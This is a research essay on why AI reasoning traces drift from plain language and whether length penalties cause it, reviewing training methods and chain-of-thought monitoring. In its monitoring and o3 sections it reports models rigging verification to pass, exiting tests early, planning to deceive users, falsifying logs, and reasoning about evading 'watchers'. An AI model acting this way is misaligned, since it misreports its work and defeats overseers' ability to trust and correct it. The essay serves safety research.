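# Drift of AI reasoning traces away from ordinary language, and whether length penalties cause it

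## Reasoning traces, how reinforcement learning shapes them, and what a length penalty is

Reasoning models are large language models that write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace can read like a student's scratch paper, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes leading models whose traces increasingly contain nonstandard, ungrammatical and occasionally unreadable language. One explanation is that developers reward shorter traces and the models respond by developing a compressed dialect, meaning a persistent way of writing that departs from ordinary vocabulary, grammar or word meaning.

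That explanation links several properties that don't always occur together. A trace can be short or strange without being both, and a perfectly readable trace can leave out what actually led to the answer.

### Tokens and traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. It produces each token by running the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and the depth of that stack limits how many dependent steps of computation it can do per token. The model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps in a reasoning trace. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to the working that people jot down during a hard maths problem, because the model writes an intermediate result and then reads it back as input for the next step.

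Proofs about the transformer, the architecture that underlies nearly all current language models, support the analogy. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly can solve only a narrow class of problems, roughly those that can be solved by many simple operations done in parallel. With T steps of intermediate text, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can. In the paper's experiments, intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each result feeds the next, especially in models with few layers.

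The number of steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds a good deal on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. These results concern what a transformer could compute in principle, and they don't require the tokens to be in English or any other human language. They suggest, however, that a model can't solve some problems if its trace is too short.

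### One step of reinforcement learning

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, most of it written by people. In midtraining, it learns from a smaller, more selective body of material that often includes traces written by earlier models. Reinforcement learning comes after that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Reflection that went through two stages of midtraining, with material on science, programming and software engineering, and then four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which it generated over 100 million rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a training problem, including both the trace and the answer. Midtraining makes the cause of drift harder to identify, because a model can pick up a way of writing there before its own reinforcement learning begins.

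*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. In each training step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A program then checked the final answers, comparing maths answers with known results and running code against test cases. A rollout earned reward for a correct answer and for a trace placed between the required tags.

The training algorithm then compared each rollout with the others for the same question. It subtracted the group's average score from each rollout's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all 16 rollouts used the tags properly and four were correct, each correct rollout got about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusted the model to make the tokens in positive rollouts more probable and those in negative rollouts less probable.

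*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that each rollout is scored as a whole, so every token in it gets the same credit. A correct rollout might contain one decisive insight, a long digression and a word used in an odd sense, and the update makes all of them more likely. Over many rollouts much of this should average out, since the digression will also turn up in failures. But training does little to remove a quirk that does no harm. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that when all the rollouts for a question get the same score, there is no learning signal.

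This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the final result and not on the wording of the trace. The tag requirement in DeepSeek's recipe specifies only where the trace goes. Nothing in such a reward favours readable English, and R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within single traces.

Traces often stay readable mostly because models learn from human text first. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that the traces most useful for reaching a right answer are therefore likely to be in human language too, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens them. Some training recipes also include a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek's penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every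 400 steps, so the reference moved with the model. Other developers leave the penalty out. According to Sullivan and Koller, outcome-based training creates conditions in which drift can arise but does not by itself cause it.

### Why developers shorten traces

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, though DeepSeek had not rewarded length directly. Some of the added length is useful, but part of it is probably waste, since *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that training on a pure outcome reward tends to produce overthinking.

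OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so longer traces cost customers more. Its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that the company's programming interface hides these tokens from customers, but they still take up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. In an example on OpenAI's developer forum, in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 300 for the answer. The customer is billed for about 3,300 tokens and never sees roughly nine-tenths of them. Long traces also take time. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes documentation from the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, that warned of waits from a few seconds to several minutes.

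A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. If two rollouts are both correct but one has 2,000 tokens and the other 6,000, an outcome reward scores them equally. With a length penalty, the shorter one scores higher, and the update favours its tokens. Some developers instead set a token budget, which is a target length, and reduce the reward for outputs that miss it, sometimes for being too short as well as too long.

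The penalty has the most effect on problems that the model already solves every time. When all 16 rollouts are correct, they get the same outcome reward, so the model learns nothing from that reward alone. With a length penalty, their rewards differ only because of length, so the update trains the model only to write shorter responses.

This kind of length penalty depends only on the number of tokens, and a model can reduce that number in several ways. It can drop false starts and repeated checks. It can leave out steps it can carry out inside its layers. It can also express the same steps in fewer tokens, which is compression in the strict sense and the only one of these methods that leads naturally to a dialect. Word meanings can also shift without making the trace shorter. This is usually called semantic drift, and a length penalty would not obviously explain it.

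### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow the text of a trace, regardless of whether the reasoning is good. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts a trace as legible even if the reasoning is confused or takes a wrong approach, so long as a reader can follow it.

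Faithfulness is the extent to which a trace states the considerations that actually determined the answer. It is much harder to establish, since nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers therefore often fall back on a hint test, as in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). They plant a cue in the prompt and, when it sways the model's answer, check whether the model mentions it. The result can depend heavily on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

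A trace can be easy to read and still mislead the reader about how the model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult diagnosis problems and compared how often they answered correctly with and without a particular patient attribute. Even in cases that the models could hardly ever get right without a trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the traces almost never disclosed this influence.

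Monitorability is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition Bürger and colleagues take from Guan and colleagues. The property might be whether the model cheated, or whether a hint influenced it. The monitor can be a person but is usually another language model.

A garbled trace can do well on this measure. Baker and colleagues print a trace in which a coding agent, faced with a hard repair, considered whether to "fudge" the task by making a verification function always return true. If the same plan were shortened to "verify hard, fudge, always true, tests ok" (an invented example), it would be ungrammatical, but a monitor would still have good grounds to flag it. Emmons and colleagues score legibility separately from whether a trace contains the necessary reasoning. A trace in a language the user cannot read gets the lowest mark for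 legibility, but it can still get full marks for containing the necessary reasoning if a translator finds every step there.

How much a monitor can learn also depends on what it is looking for. *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes tests in which models received clues. When a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. The diagnosis results seem to conflict with this, perhaps because those models needed a trace to reach the answer but not necessarily to take the patient's sex into account. A model might, for instance, have to convert laboratory values in writing but then be able to account for another attribute in a single pass through its layers. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Bürger and colleagues also report failures where the model could not process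 the attribute separately from its written working. They conjecture that monitoring becomes dependable only when processing the monitored property itself takes enough consecutive steps.

### Why safety researchers read traces

The best-known argument for reading traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It gives two reasons to expect traces to be informative. First, information in a transformer can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Second, models tend to reason in writing even on tasks they could do without it. Korbak and colleagues accept that people may not understand a trace even when the model needs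 it, since a model could in principle use tokens with private meanings. They thought that habits learned from human text in pretraining prevented this in the models of the time. Drift in the language of traces gives reason to doubt that assumption.

Baker and colleagues provide practical evidence that reading traces helps catch cheating. While OpenAI was training one of its most advanced models on coding tasks, the model found two ways to cheat its automated tests. It could exit the program before all of the tests had run, or raise an error that skipped them. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cases when it could read the trace as well as the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions. Traces have also been useful for other purposes, such as showing that a model realised it was being evaluated.

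In their position paper, Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose all this through ordinary training decisions. Heavier use of outcome-based reinforcement learning might move traces away from legible English, because human writing and human judgement would no longer be the main influences on the text. Direct supervision of the trace, which for them includes making it shorter, might leave it less faithful. They specifically mention that a length penalty could lead a model to skip important reasoning steps. They treat this risk of missing content separately from the drift in language, which they attribute to the scaling up of reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues note that shorter traces give a monitor less information, though they had not yet found this to be a problem.

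New architectures are another risk on the list. According to Hashim, The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique that allows more computation before each written token. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If such a technique spread, reasoning could disappear from traces even if their wording stayed normal.

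### What the text looks like

An ordinary trace can be conversational. *DeepSeek-R1* includes one in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero, partway through an algebra problem, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back over its steps in plain English.

As an example of clipped text, Sullivan and Koller reproduce a line of "Claudish", a nickname for the prose style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The line does not come from a reasoning trace. The plain-English version beside it, "Only owners can merge", is three words shorter, so text can sound compressed without saving any words.

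The strange sample, also in Sullivan and Koller, comes from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes "But forging above", stray quotation marks, "Ear illusions" and then "Now final code steps". An outside reader can tell little from it except that code comes next.

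## Theory: why optimisation might change the language of a trace

A length penalty can explain clipped or strange traces only if it favours changes in wording, not just less writing. Whether it does depends partly on the penalty's formula.

### Three penalty formulas

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct rollout with the other correct rollouts for the same problem. Their reward is

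R = correct × (1 − α·σ(z))

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number z is the rollout's standardised length: its length minus the average for the correct rollouts, divided by their standard deviation. The sigmoid function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose α is 0.4 and four correct rollouts have 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens. Their average length is 1,100 tokens and the standard deviation is about 224, so z ranges from −1.34 to +1.34. The rewards are about 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68. A wrong rollout gets 0, however short it is. As long as α is below 1, even a very long correct answer earns a higher reward than any wrong one.

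If all four lengths were ten times greater, the rewards would be the same. Arora and Zanette chose this design so that the penalty would not disproportionately affect hard problems, which need longer traces. But the rewards would also be the same for rollouts of 1,094, 1,098, 1,102 and 1,106 tokens, so the penalty doesn't weaken as traces get shorter and more alike. Once every correct rollout follows the same plan, dropping a few articles can raise the reward as much as dropping a whole verification step did earlier in training.

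The effect on a long rollout also depends on how many of the other rollouts fail. Arora and Zanette subtract from each rollout's reward the average reward of the others. With only the four correct rollouts above, the longest scores 0.68, below the others' average of 0.84, so the update makes it less likely. Adding four wrong rollouts lowers that average to 0.36, so the update makes the same long rollout more likely, along with any odd wording in it.

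Later work has kept the basic idea. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) includes this formula among the methods it compares, along with one that adjusts the penalty to the model's accuracy on each problem. *ERR+* (2026) standardises length across all rollouts for a problem, and also subtracts reward from wrong answers that are longer than average.

A token budget works differently. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem and use the reward

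R = correct − α·|target − length|

They set α at 0.0003 and drew targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. At that α, a correct answer has to miss its target by more than 3,300 tokens before it scores lower than a wrong answer that hits its target exactly. With a stronger penalty of α = 0.002 and a target of 50 tokens, a correct answer of 550 tokens scores 1 − 0.002 × 500 = 0, the same as a wrong answer of exactly 50 tokens. A correct answer of 650 tokens scores −0.2, so a model that needs that many tokens would score higher by guessing in 50.

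The budget also penalises answers that are too short. If the target is 2,000 tokens and α is 0.0003, a correct answer of 400 tokens loses 0.48. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that this reward pushes the model towards the target even when it could answer correctly with fewer tokens. A two-sided budget larger than the model needs therefore rewards padding, which could make a trace strange without compressing it.

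Their second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling. A correct answer that uses exactly the budget earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns less. The South Korean company Naver used both versions on its model HyperCLOVA X THINK. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the two-sided budget and then for about 100 with the ceiling, to shorten its reasoning where possible.

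A third formula adds a margin of w tokens on either side of the target within which length costs nothing:

R = correct − α·max(0, |target − length| − w)

With α = 0.002, a target of 50 and a margin of 50, a correct answer gets the full reward of 1 if it has at most 100 tokens, and 0.1 if it has 550.

The margin matters because Aggarwal and Welleck used the same training algorithm as DeepSeek, which normally divides scores by their spread within the group. If every rollout is correct and over the target, that division cancels α. Overruns of 10, 20 and 30 tokens then produce updates as strong as overruns of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and a smaller α doesn't weaken them. With a margin, correct rollouts inside it get equal scores, so saving a few more words doesn't raise a rollout's score.

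### What a token count leaves open

All three formulas count only tokens. A model could shorten a correct trace from 1,000 tokens to 700 by leaving out a 300-token check of its work, by dropping 300 articles, pronouns and linking words, or by replacing an 11-token phrase that occurs 30 times with a one-token label. Each version gives the same answer and so earns the same reward, though only the last two change the language.

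Some of these savings are easier to learn than others, because training can reinforce only what the model already writes occasionally. Models sometimes stop without checking their work, and the human text they learned from includes many notes that leave out "a" and "the". A private label is harder to learn because it saves nothing unless the model uses it consistently and interprets it correctly later in the trace. Even then, it may not save tokens, since most common English words are already one token each, while an invented abbreviation often splits into several. A token penalty should therefore favour familiar words in new senses over new spellings.

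*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape language models, describes the length term in Aggarwal and Welleck's reward as a tie-breaker. Many different traces lead to the right answer, and a small extra term can move the model from one way of reasoning to another. But two traces that reach the right answer at the same length still get the same reward, even if only one is readable.

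These methods seem to shorten traces mostly by leaving things out. Arora and Zanette report that a model with 7 billion parameters used about 50% fewer tokens on primary-school maths problems, 30% fewer on a harder set and 16% fewer on competition problems, with little or no loss of accuracy. If the model had learned a denser language, the reductions would probably have been more even. The pattern better fits a model that stops repeating itself on easy problems, though it doesn't rule out some compression. Similarly, *The Policy Cliff* notes that Aggarwal and Welleck's model solved problems directly on small budgets and corrected itself at length on large ones.

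There is also a limit to how much a model can omit. Arora and Zanette argue that their penalty need not reduce accuracy, but they assume an idealised model that can give any response any probability. Such a model could write the answer without any reasoning. A real model needs some of its tokens to work out the answer, and stronger pressure to be brief can make it fail. *Think Right* (2025) reports that simply favouring shorter rollouts drastically reduced both length and accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that accuracy under a length penalty often collapses abruptly, early in training. The case for a dialect is strongest just before accuracy collapses, when the model has cut everything it can do without and can shorten its trace further only by changing how it writes, though the same pressure could also just make it guess.

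### Codes that artificial agents invent

Research on emergent communication, where neural networks develop their own signals to solve a task, offers a simpler setting for testing whether a length penalty produces a compact code.

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained two small networks to play a signalling game. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a message of up to 30 symbols, from which the listener had to identify the input. Training depended only on the listener's guess. As with words in human languages, some inputs were much more common than others, and the most common came up about 13% of the time.

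Human languages tend to have short forms for frequent words, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. These networks did the reverse, giving the most frequent inputs the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, their messages averaged 29.4 symbols (weighted by how often each input came up), and many repeated one symbol over and over. The researchers traced this to the listener, which could tell long messages apart more easily even before training, and to the lack of any pressure on the speaker to be brief.

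When Chaabouni and colleagues penalised the speaker for each symbol, the average message fell to 7.2 symbols and frequent inputs got shorter messages. On the same measure, English words average 3.7 letters. The experiment is the best support in this literature for the length-penalty explanation, since the networks developed a compact code only when length was penalised. However, fewer training runs succeeded with the penalty, and when it was strong enough the networks never learned to communicate.

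A follow-up, *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020), complicates the result. It replaced individual symbols at random to see which ones affected the listener's guess. Without a length penalty, only 11% did, or about three per message, and they came at the end. With a length penalty alone, messages stayed close to the maximum length. They became short only when the listener also had to guess after every symbol, which rewarded the speaker for putting the information first. The average length then fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.5.

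The two studies probably got different results because they applied the length penalty differently. Chaabouni and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 0.5 per symbol. Rita and colleagues used a penalty that rose with accuracy, from less than 0.001 at 90% accuracy to 0.1 when communication was perfect, so it nearly disappeared when shorter messages caused mistakes. Arora and Zanette's reward similarly limits shortening, because a trace too short to reach the right answer receives no reward.

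Even in the successful version, about 40% of the symbols made no difference to the listener. Some useless text can therefore remain despite a length penalty, and finding it in a trace doesn't show that the model was trained without one.

### Drift in agents that began with human language

The networks in those two studies started with no language. Other experiments began with models trained on human text, which are closer to reasoning models, and these models' language changed without any reward for brevity.

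In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) joined a French-to-English translation model to an English-to-German one and trained the pair only on the final German. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, but the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One English message ended with the word "table" six times in a row. In 15 of the 35 sentences where the reference had "child", one model wrote "punk", and the German model still produced German that referred to a child.

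The messages tended to become extremely long, so the researchers capped them at the length of the French sentence. The drifted model also left out small grammatical words, producing "to" only 22% of the time when the reference contained it. But the same model filled space with repeated words, so missing grammatical words are weak evidence of pressure to be brief.

The drift caused by the task reward did not help with the task either. Lee and colleagues also rewarded English that was probable under a separate language model and that fitted a picture of the scene. The best of these versions brought the English score back to 26.2 and raised the German score to 27.9, which was higher than with drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) also found that a method for limiting drift improved performance on the task.

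Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, show that such drift can be invisible in the text. They trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. They distinguish three kinds of drift: structural drift, a loss of grammar; semantic drift, in which words no longer fit the picture; and pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and listener attach a meaning to a message that a human would not.

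Trained on task reward alone, an image-captioning model produced "it is camping camping", with the word repeated many more times. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the grammar. But people who read the messages chose the right picture only 69% of the time, compared with 62% without the penalty and 78% for the original captions.

In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. The trained listener picked the right picture 96% of the time, and human readers did so 88% of the time. For one pair of pictures, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both, and the listener still picked the right one. The sentence was fluent and accurate but carried information that no human reader could get from it. A trace could in principle carry information in the same way, so being readable doesn't rule out private meanings.

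### Where the analogy fails

Reasoning models are first trained on far more human text than these agents were. For the networks trained from scratch, nothing favoured one code over another except the listener's bias towards length. A reasoning model already has a language that works, and reinforcement learning can reinforce a departure from it only once the model has sampled one.

Messages in the signalling game also have less to do than reasoning traces. A message only has to identify one of 1,000 inputs, and two symbols from an alphabet of 40 are enough for that. A trace has to carry out a computation as well, which a short label for the problem can't do.

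In one respect, private conventions should develop more easily in a reasoning model than between a separate speaker and listener, because the same network writes and reads the trace. When training changes how the network uses a word, it can also change how the network interprets that word. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute pragmatic drift to speakers and listeners learning together, and a model that reads its own trace is an extreme case. But the model also relies on its knowledge of English for both writing and reading, which initially favours ordinary wording.

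The experiments therefore show that a length penalty can produce a compact code, and that task reward alone can move a model away from human language. They can't show how often either happens in a large reasoning model.

### Rival explanations

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), lists six possible causes of strange traces and observations that might distinguish between them. Several of these causes do not require a length penalty.

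If the cause is compression, the trace should contain the same steps in fewer tokens, and removing or rewording the text should make the model less accurate. 1a3orn also expects the words to follow the frequency pattern of human languages, with a few very common words and many rare ones. This is a weak test, because even random typing can reproduce some of the regularities of human vocabulary, as Chaabouni and colleagues point out.

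A commenter on the post argues that private codes are almost inevitable, because a model that can call a plan "firm", "robust", "sound" or any of five other near-synonyms could use the choice to pass itself three bits of information. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to add a private code on top of those meanings. This is a persuasive explanation of why codes might be rare, but the "Mike has a hat" case shows that training can produce one anyway.

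Semantic drift changes the language of a trace without making it more efficient. 1a3orn compares it to the speech of an isolated island, which changes over the centuries without becoming better suited to the place. If semantic drift is the whole explanation, training a model to keep to human language should not reduce its performance. 1a3orn thinks it would, somewhat, and DeepSeek did report a slight loss when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. The translation experiments suggest otherwise, but they used much smaller models and a simpler task.

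Useless text may also persist because, when it happens to follow good reasoning, it shares the credit for the correct answer. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks from a winning game. Another commenter quotes Meta's report on its coding model CWM, which says that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". A one-sided length penalty should reduce such text, because useless tokens would lower the reward, but a two-sided budget that is too generous could increase it.

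Leftover text may still be useful. It could give the model more passes through its layers before the next real step, or push an unproductive line of thought further back in the context, which 1a3orn calls a context refresh. Deleting the text would then lower accuracy, even though the words mean nothing. A better test of whether the words matter is to replace them with other filler of the same length, similar to the random substitutions that Rita and colleagues used. Any such test is imperfect, because an edited trace is unlike those the model normally writes, and that alone can lower accuracy.

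Unstable training could also produce gibberish. If updates are too large or sampling is too random, the model may lose some of its command of language. This gibberish should vary between repeated runs, affect answers as well as traces, and usually come with falling accuracy. Length penalties can themselves cause a run to collapse, so gibberish that appears after a developer adds one is not necessarily compression.

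Clipped traces may instead imitate human notes. Pretraining text includes lab notebooks, chat messages and code comments, all of which leave out words that the reader can supply. Someone who knows the genre should be able to expand such a trace into full sentences without changing the result. A length penalty could make this existing human style more common without creating a new dialect.

If a model instead inherited its habits from an earlier model during midtraining, the odd wording should be present before the model's own reinforcement learning starts, and related models should share it. Even if a length penalty shaped the earlier model, experiments on the later one would not reveal that.

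Later fine-tuning could have similar side effects. Developers often adjust the tone or length of a finished model's answers, and this could also change its traces because the same network writes both. If this is the cause, the traces should differ between the versions before and after fine-tuning, and the answers would probably show the same change.

1a3orn also finds it implausible that models use strange words to deliberately conceal their reasoning, if developers don't train on the content of traces. A model doing this should use strange words more often when it has reason to expect scrutiny. But OpenAI's o3 used "marinade" less often on puzzles about AI alignment (about 6,900 times the rate in human text) than on science puzzles (about 8,300 times).

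The causes can also combine over time. In 1a3orn's example, odd tokens begin as accidents, later help the model leave an unproductive line of thought, and eventually become part of its reasoning. Removing the tokens from the finished model's traces would show that they matter, but not how they got there. Better evidence of their origin comes from comparing two training runs that start from the same model and use the same problems and settings, with a length penalty in only one.

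The run without a penalty also needs a high length limit. A rollout that reaches the limit before it gives an answer usually earns no reward, so a tight limit acts as a length penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* set the limit at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start of training. The last column of the table assumes a limit that rollouts rarely reach.

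| Explanation | Token savings | Repetition | Load-bearing text | Matched run without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Yes, with the same steps still present | Little | Yes; removing it lowers accuracy | Much less of the dialect |
| Semantic drift | None needed | No clear prediction | Often, but plain wording may work as well | About the same drift |
| Leftover text | None; it adds tokens | Common | No, or only as filler | As much or more, unless the penalty was a generous two-sided budget |
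| Unstable training | No consistent saving | Common, often in loops | Mostly no | The same, unless the penalty caused the instability |
| Imitation of human notes | Some | Little | Yes, but full sentences work as well | Still present, perhaps less often |
| Inheritance from earlier models | Depends on the earlier traces | Depends on the earlier traces | Either | Present from the start of both runs |
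| Later fine-tuning | None needed | No clear prediction | Either | No difference until the later stage |

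## Reports from OpenAI's models: o3 and its successors

Much of the debate about strange traces began with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI hides raw traces, so outsiders know them mostly through reports from researchers who had special access. These reports leave little doubt that o3 used words in unusual ways. The cause is much less clear, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained the model.

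### What o3 wrote

The best-known sample comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a line that o3 wrote while deciding to lie about scientific data, "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The words "vantage", "overshadow", "marinade" and "parted" also recur, often where they make no obvious sense. Some passages turn into loops, and in one the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on.

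Other passages are ungrammatical but clear. The essay describes a test in which o3 had the goal of minimising environmental impact, but the user asked for the lowest cost. The model planned to deceive the user and wrote "we manipulated inputs; that is a deceptive". A monitor could flag that line without knowledge of o3's vocabulary.

Some of the odd words seem to have fairly stable meanings. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, "watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage and "cunning" means getting around constraints. "Overshadows" and "illusions" seem to change meaning with the context, and some combinations of words can't be interpreted. All these readings are inferences from context. A firmer test would be to replace "watchers" with "overseers" partway through a trace and check whether the model continued the same way.

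### Word counts and selective excerpts

The few lines of o3's reasoning quoted in papers may not be typical, because researchers tend to quote what is striking. One sceptic guessed that the published excerpts were about the strangest in a thousand. The anti-scheming paper provides some evidence on how typical they are. It compares how often each word appears in o3's traces with the word's frequency in general web text. The comparison covers traces from tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

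The largest ratio in these comparisons was for "overshadow", which was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces as on the web. At that ratio, a word that normally appears once in 10 million words would appear about once in 170. The odd words were also more common on GPQA than on the alignment tests, as the figures for "marinade" in the previous section show, so the vocabulary is not a product of the contrived scenarios that supply most of the memorable excerpts. The paper also includes randomly chosen traces beside most of the hand-picked ones. The sceptic accepted that the words were very common, but still doubted that the published excerpts fairly represented how o3 used them.

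Such word counts pool all the traces, so 500 uses of "marinade" in a single loop count the same as one use in each of 500 traces. Web text is also an imperfect baseline, because anyone's working notes would differ from ordinary web pages. Traces that o3 wrote earlier in training would be a better baseline.

Word counts can also miss semantic drift, since a familiar word can change its meaning without becoming unusually frequent. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen (lead author of the anti-scheming paper) and Nitishinskaya report that o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in unexpected senses. They spotted this only after extensive manual review, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were much easier to notice.

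### o3 before and after safety training

The post on metagaming also allows the better comparison, because it covers checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a stage when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make the model more capable and had not yet trained it for safety or alignment. Metagaming is when a model reasons about how someone outside its given scenario might grade, reward or monitor it.

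They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through this stage in five test scenarios. o3 rarely used these words at first but later used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. In an invented example, "aggregator" might at first mean a program that combines data for the task, and later an imagined system that combines the model's grades. A reader who knew only the ordinary meaning would misunderstand the later trace.

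Comparing checkpoints from the same training run gives much better evidence of semantic drift than a comparison with web text. It still depends on judgements about what each use of a word referred to, and OpenAI says only that the words "seem to increasingly refer" to oversight and feedback. One sceptic regards such words as jargon, well short of a new language. That fairly describes "watchers", whose new meaning is close to the ordinary one. But if the few words a model has changed are those for the people and programs checking its work, a monitor can still miss important reasoning.

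The traces from the end of this stage were odd in other ways. In one, o3 considered whether to use code after the user had told it not to, and wrote that "they can inspect vantage of conversation". In another, it wrote "Myself want to pass (complete tasks)" and inserted the words "makes illusions" in brackets. Some of o3's characteristic vocabulary was therefore present before safety training, but these excerpts don't contain the long runs of repeated words.

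One of the researchers has since argued in online discussion that reinforcement learning for capabilities changed what words meant, and that safety training was largely responsible for the repetition in phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". OpenAI's safety training for o3 included supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate example responses that included reasoning traces. The researcher was surprised that this made o3's own traces more repetitive.

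The post tracks the changes in meaning across checkpoints, but it doesn't measure how much repetition there was before and after safety training, so the evidence for that half of the account is weaker. It is also unclear why imitating examples would lead to loops. If the account is right, training directly on traces can make them harder to read, even when the training is meant to make the model safer.

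Critics of the account agree that the loops probably served no purpose, but argue that o3's traces were unusually hard to read even before safety training, compared with those of other developers' models. If so, o3 may be a poor guide to what reinforcement learning normally does.

Safety training also changed how often metagaming appeared in the traces, though not always in the same direction. In the Log Falsification test, the model has a strong incentive to falsify records. Between the last checkpoint of the capabilities stage and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of traces, and the share of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learns that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of traces, and the share of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

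OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement in Log Falsification is genuine. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In the second case, its traces could have become less informative without becoming harder to read.

The released version of o3 sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment", and the anti-scheming paper found some evidence that reasoning about being tested influenced how often the model misbehaved. But in several cases where o3 did misbehave, the researchers couldn't tell why directly from the trace.

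### Does the evidence from o3 point to length?

The loops are poor evidence for a length penalty. Writing a 14-word phrase 14 times adds 182 unnecessary words, which a penalty on longer outputs would discourage. If supervised fine-tuning caused the loops, they arose outside reinforcement learning, the stage in which a length penalty applies.

The changes in meaning don't obviously save tokens either. "Watchers" is no shorter than "graders", "scoreboard" is longer than "score", and writing "Myself" instead of "I" saves nothing. One of these words might occasionally replace a whole phrase, such as "whoever is checking my output". To show that the new meanings compress the traces, researchers would have to rewrite the traces in plain English and count the tokens in both versions.

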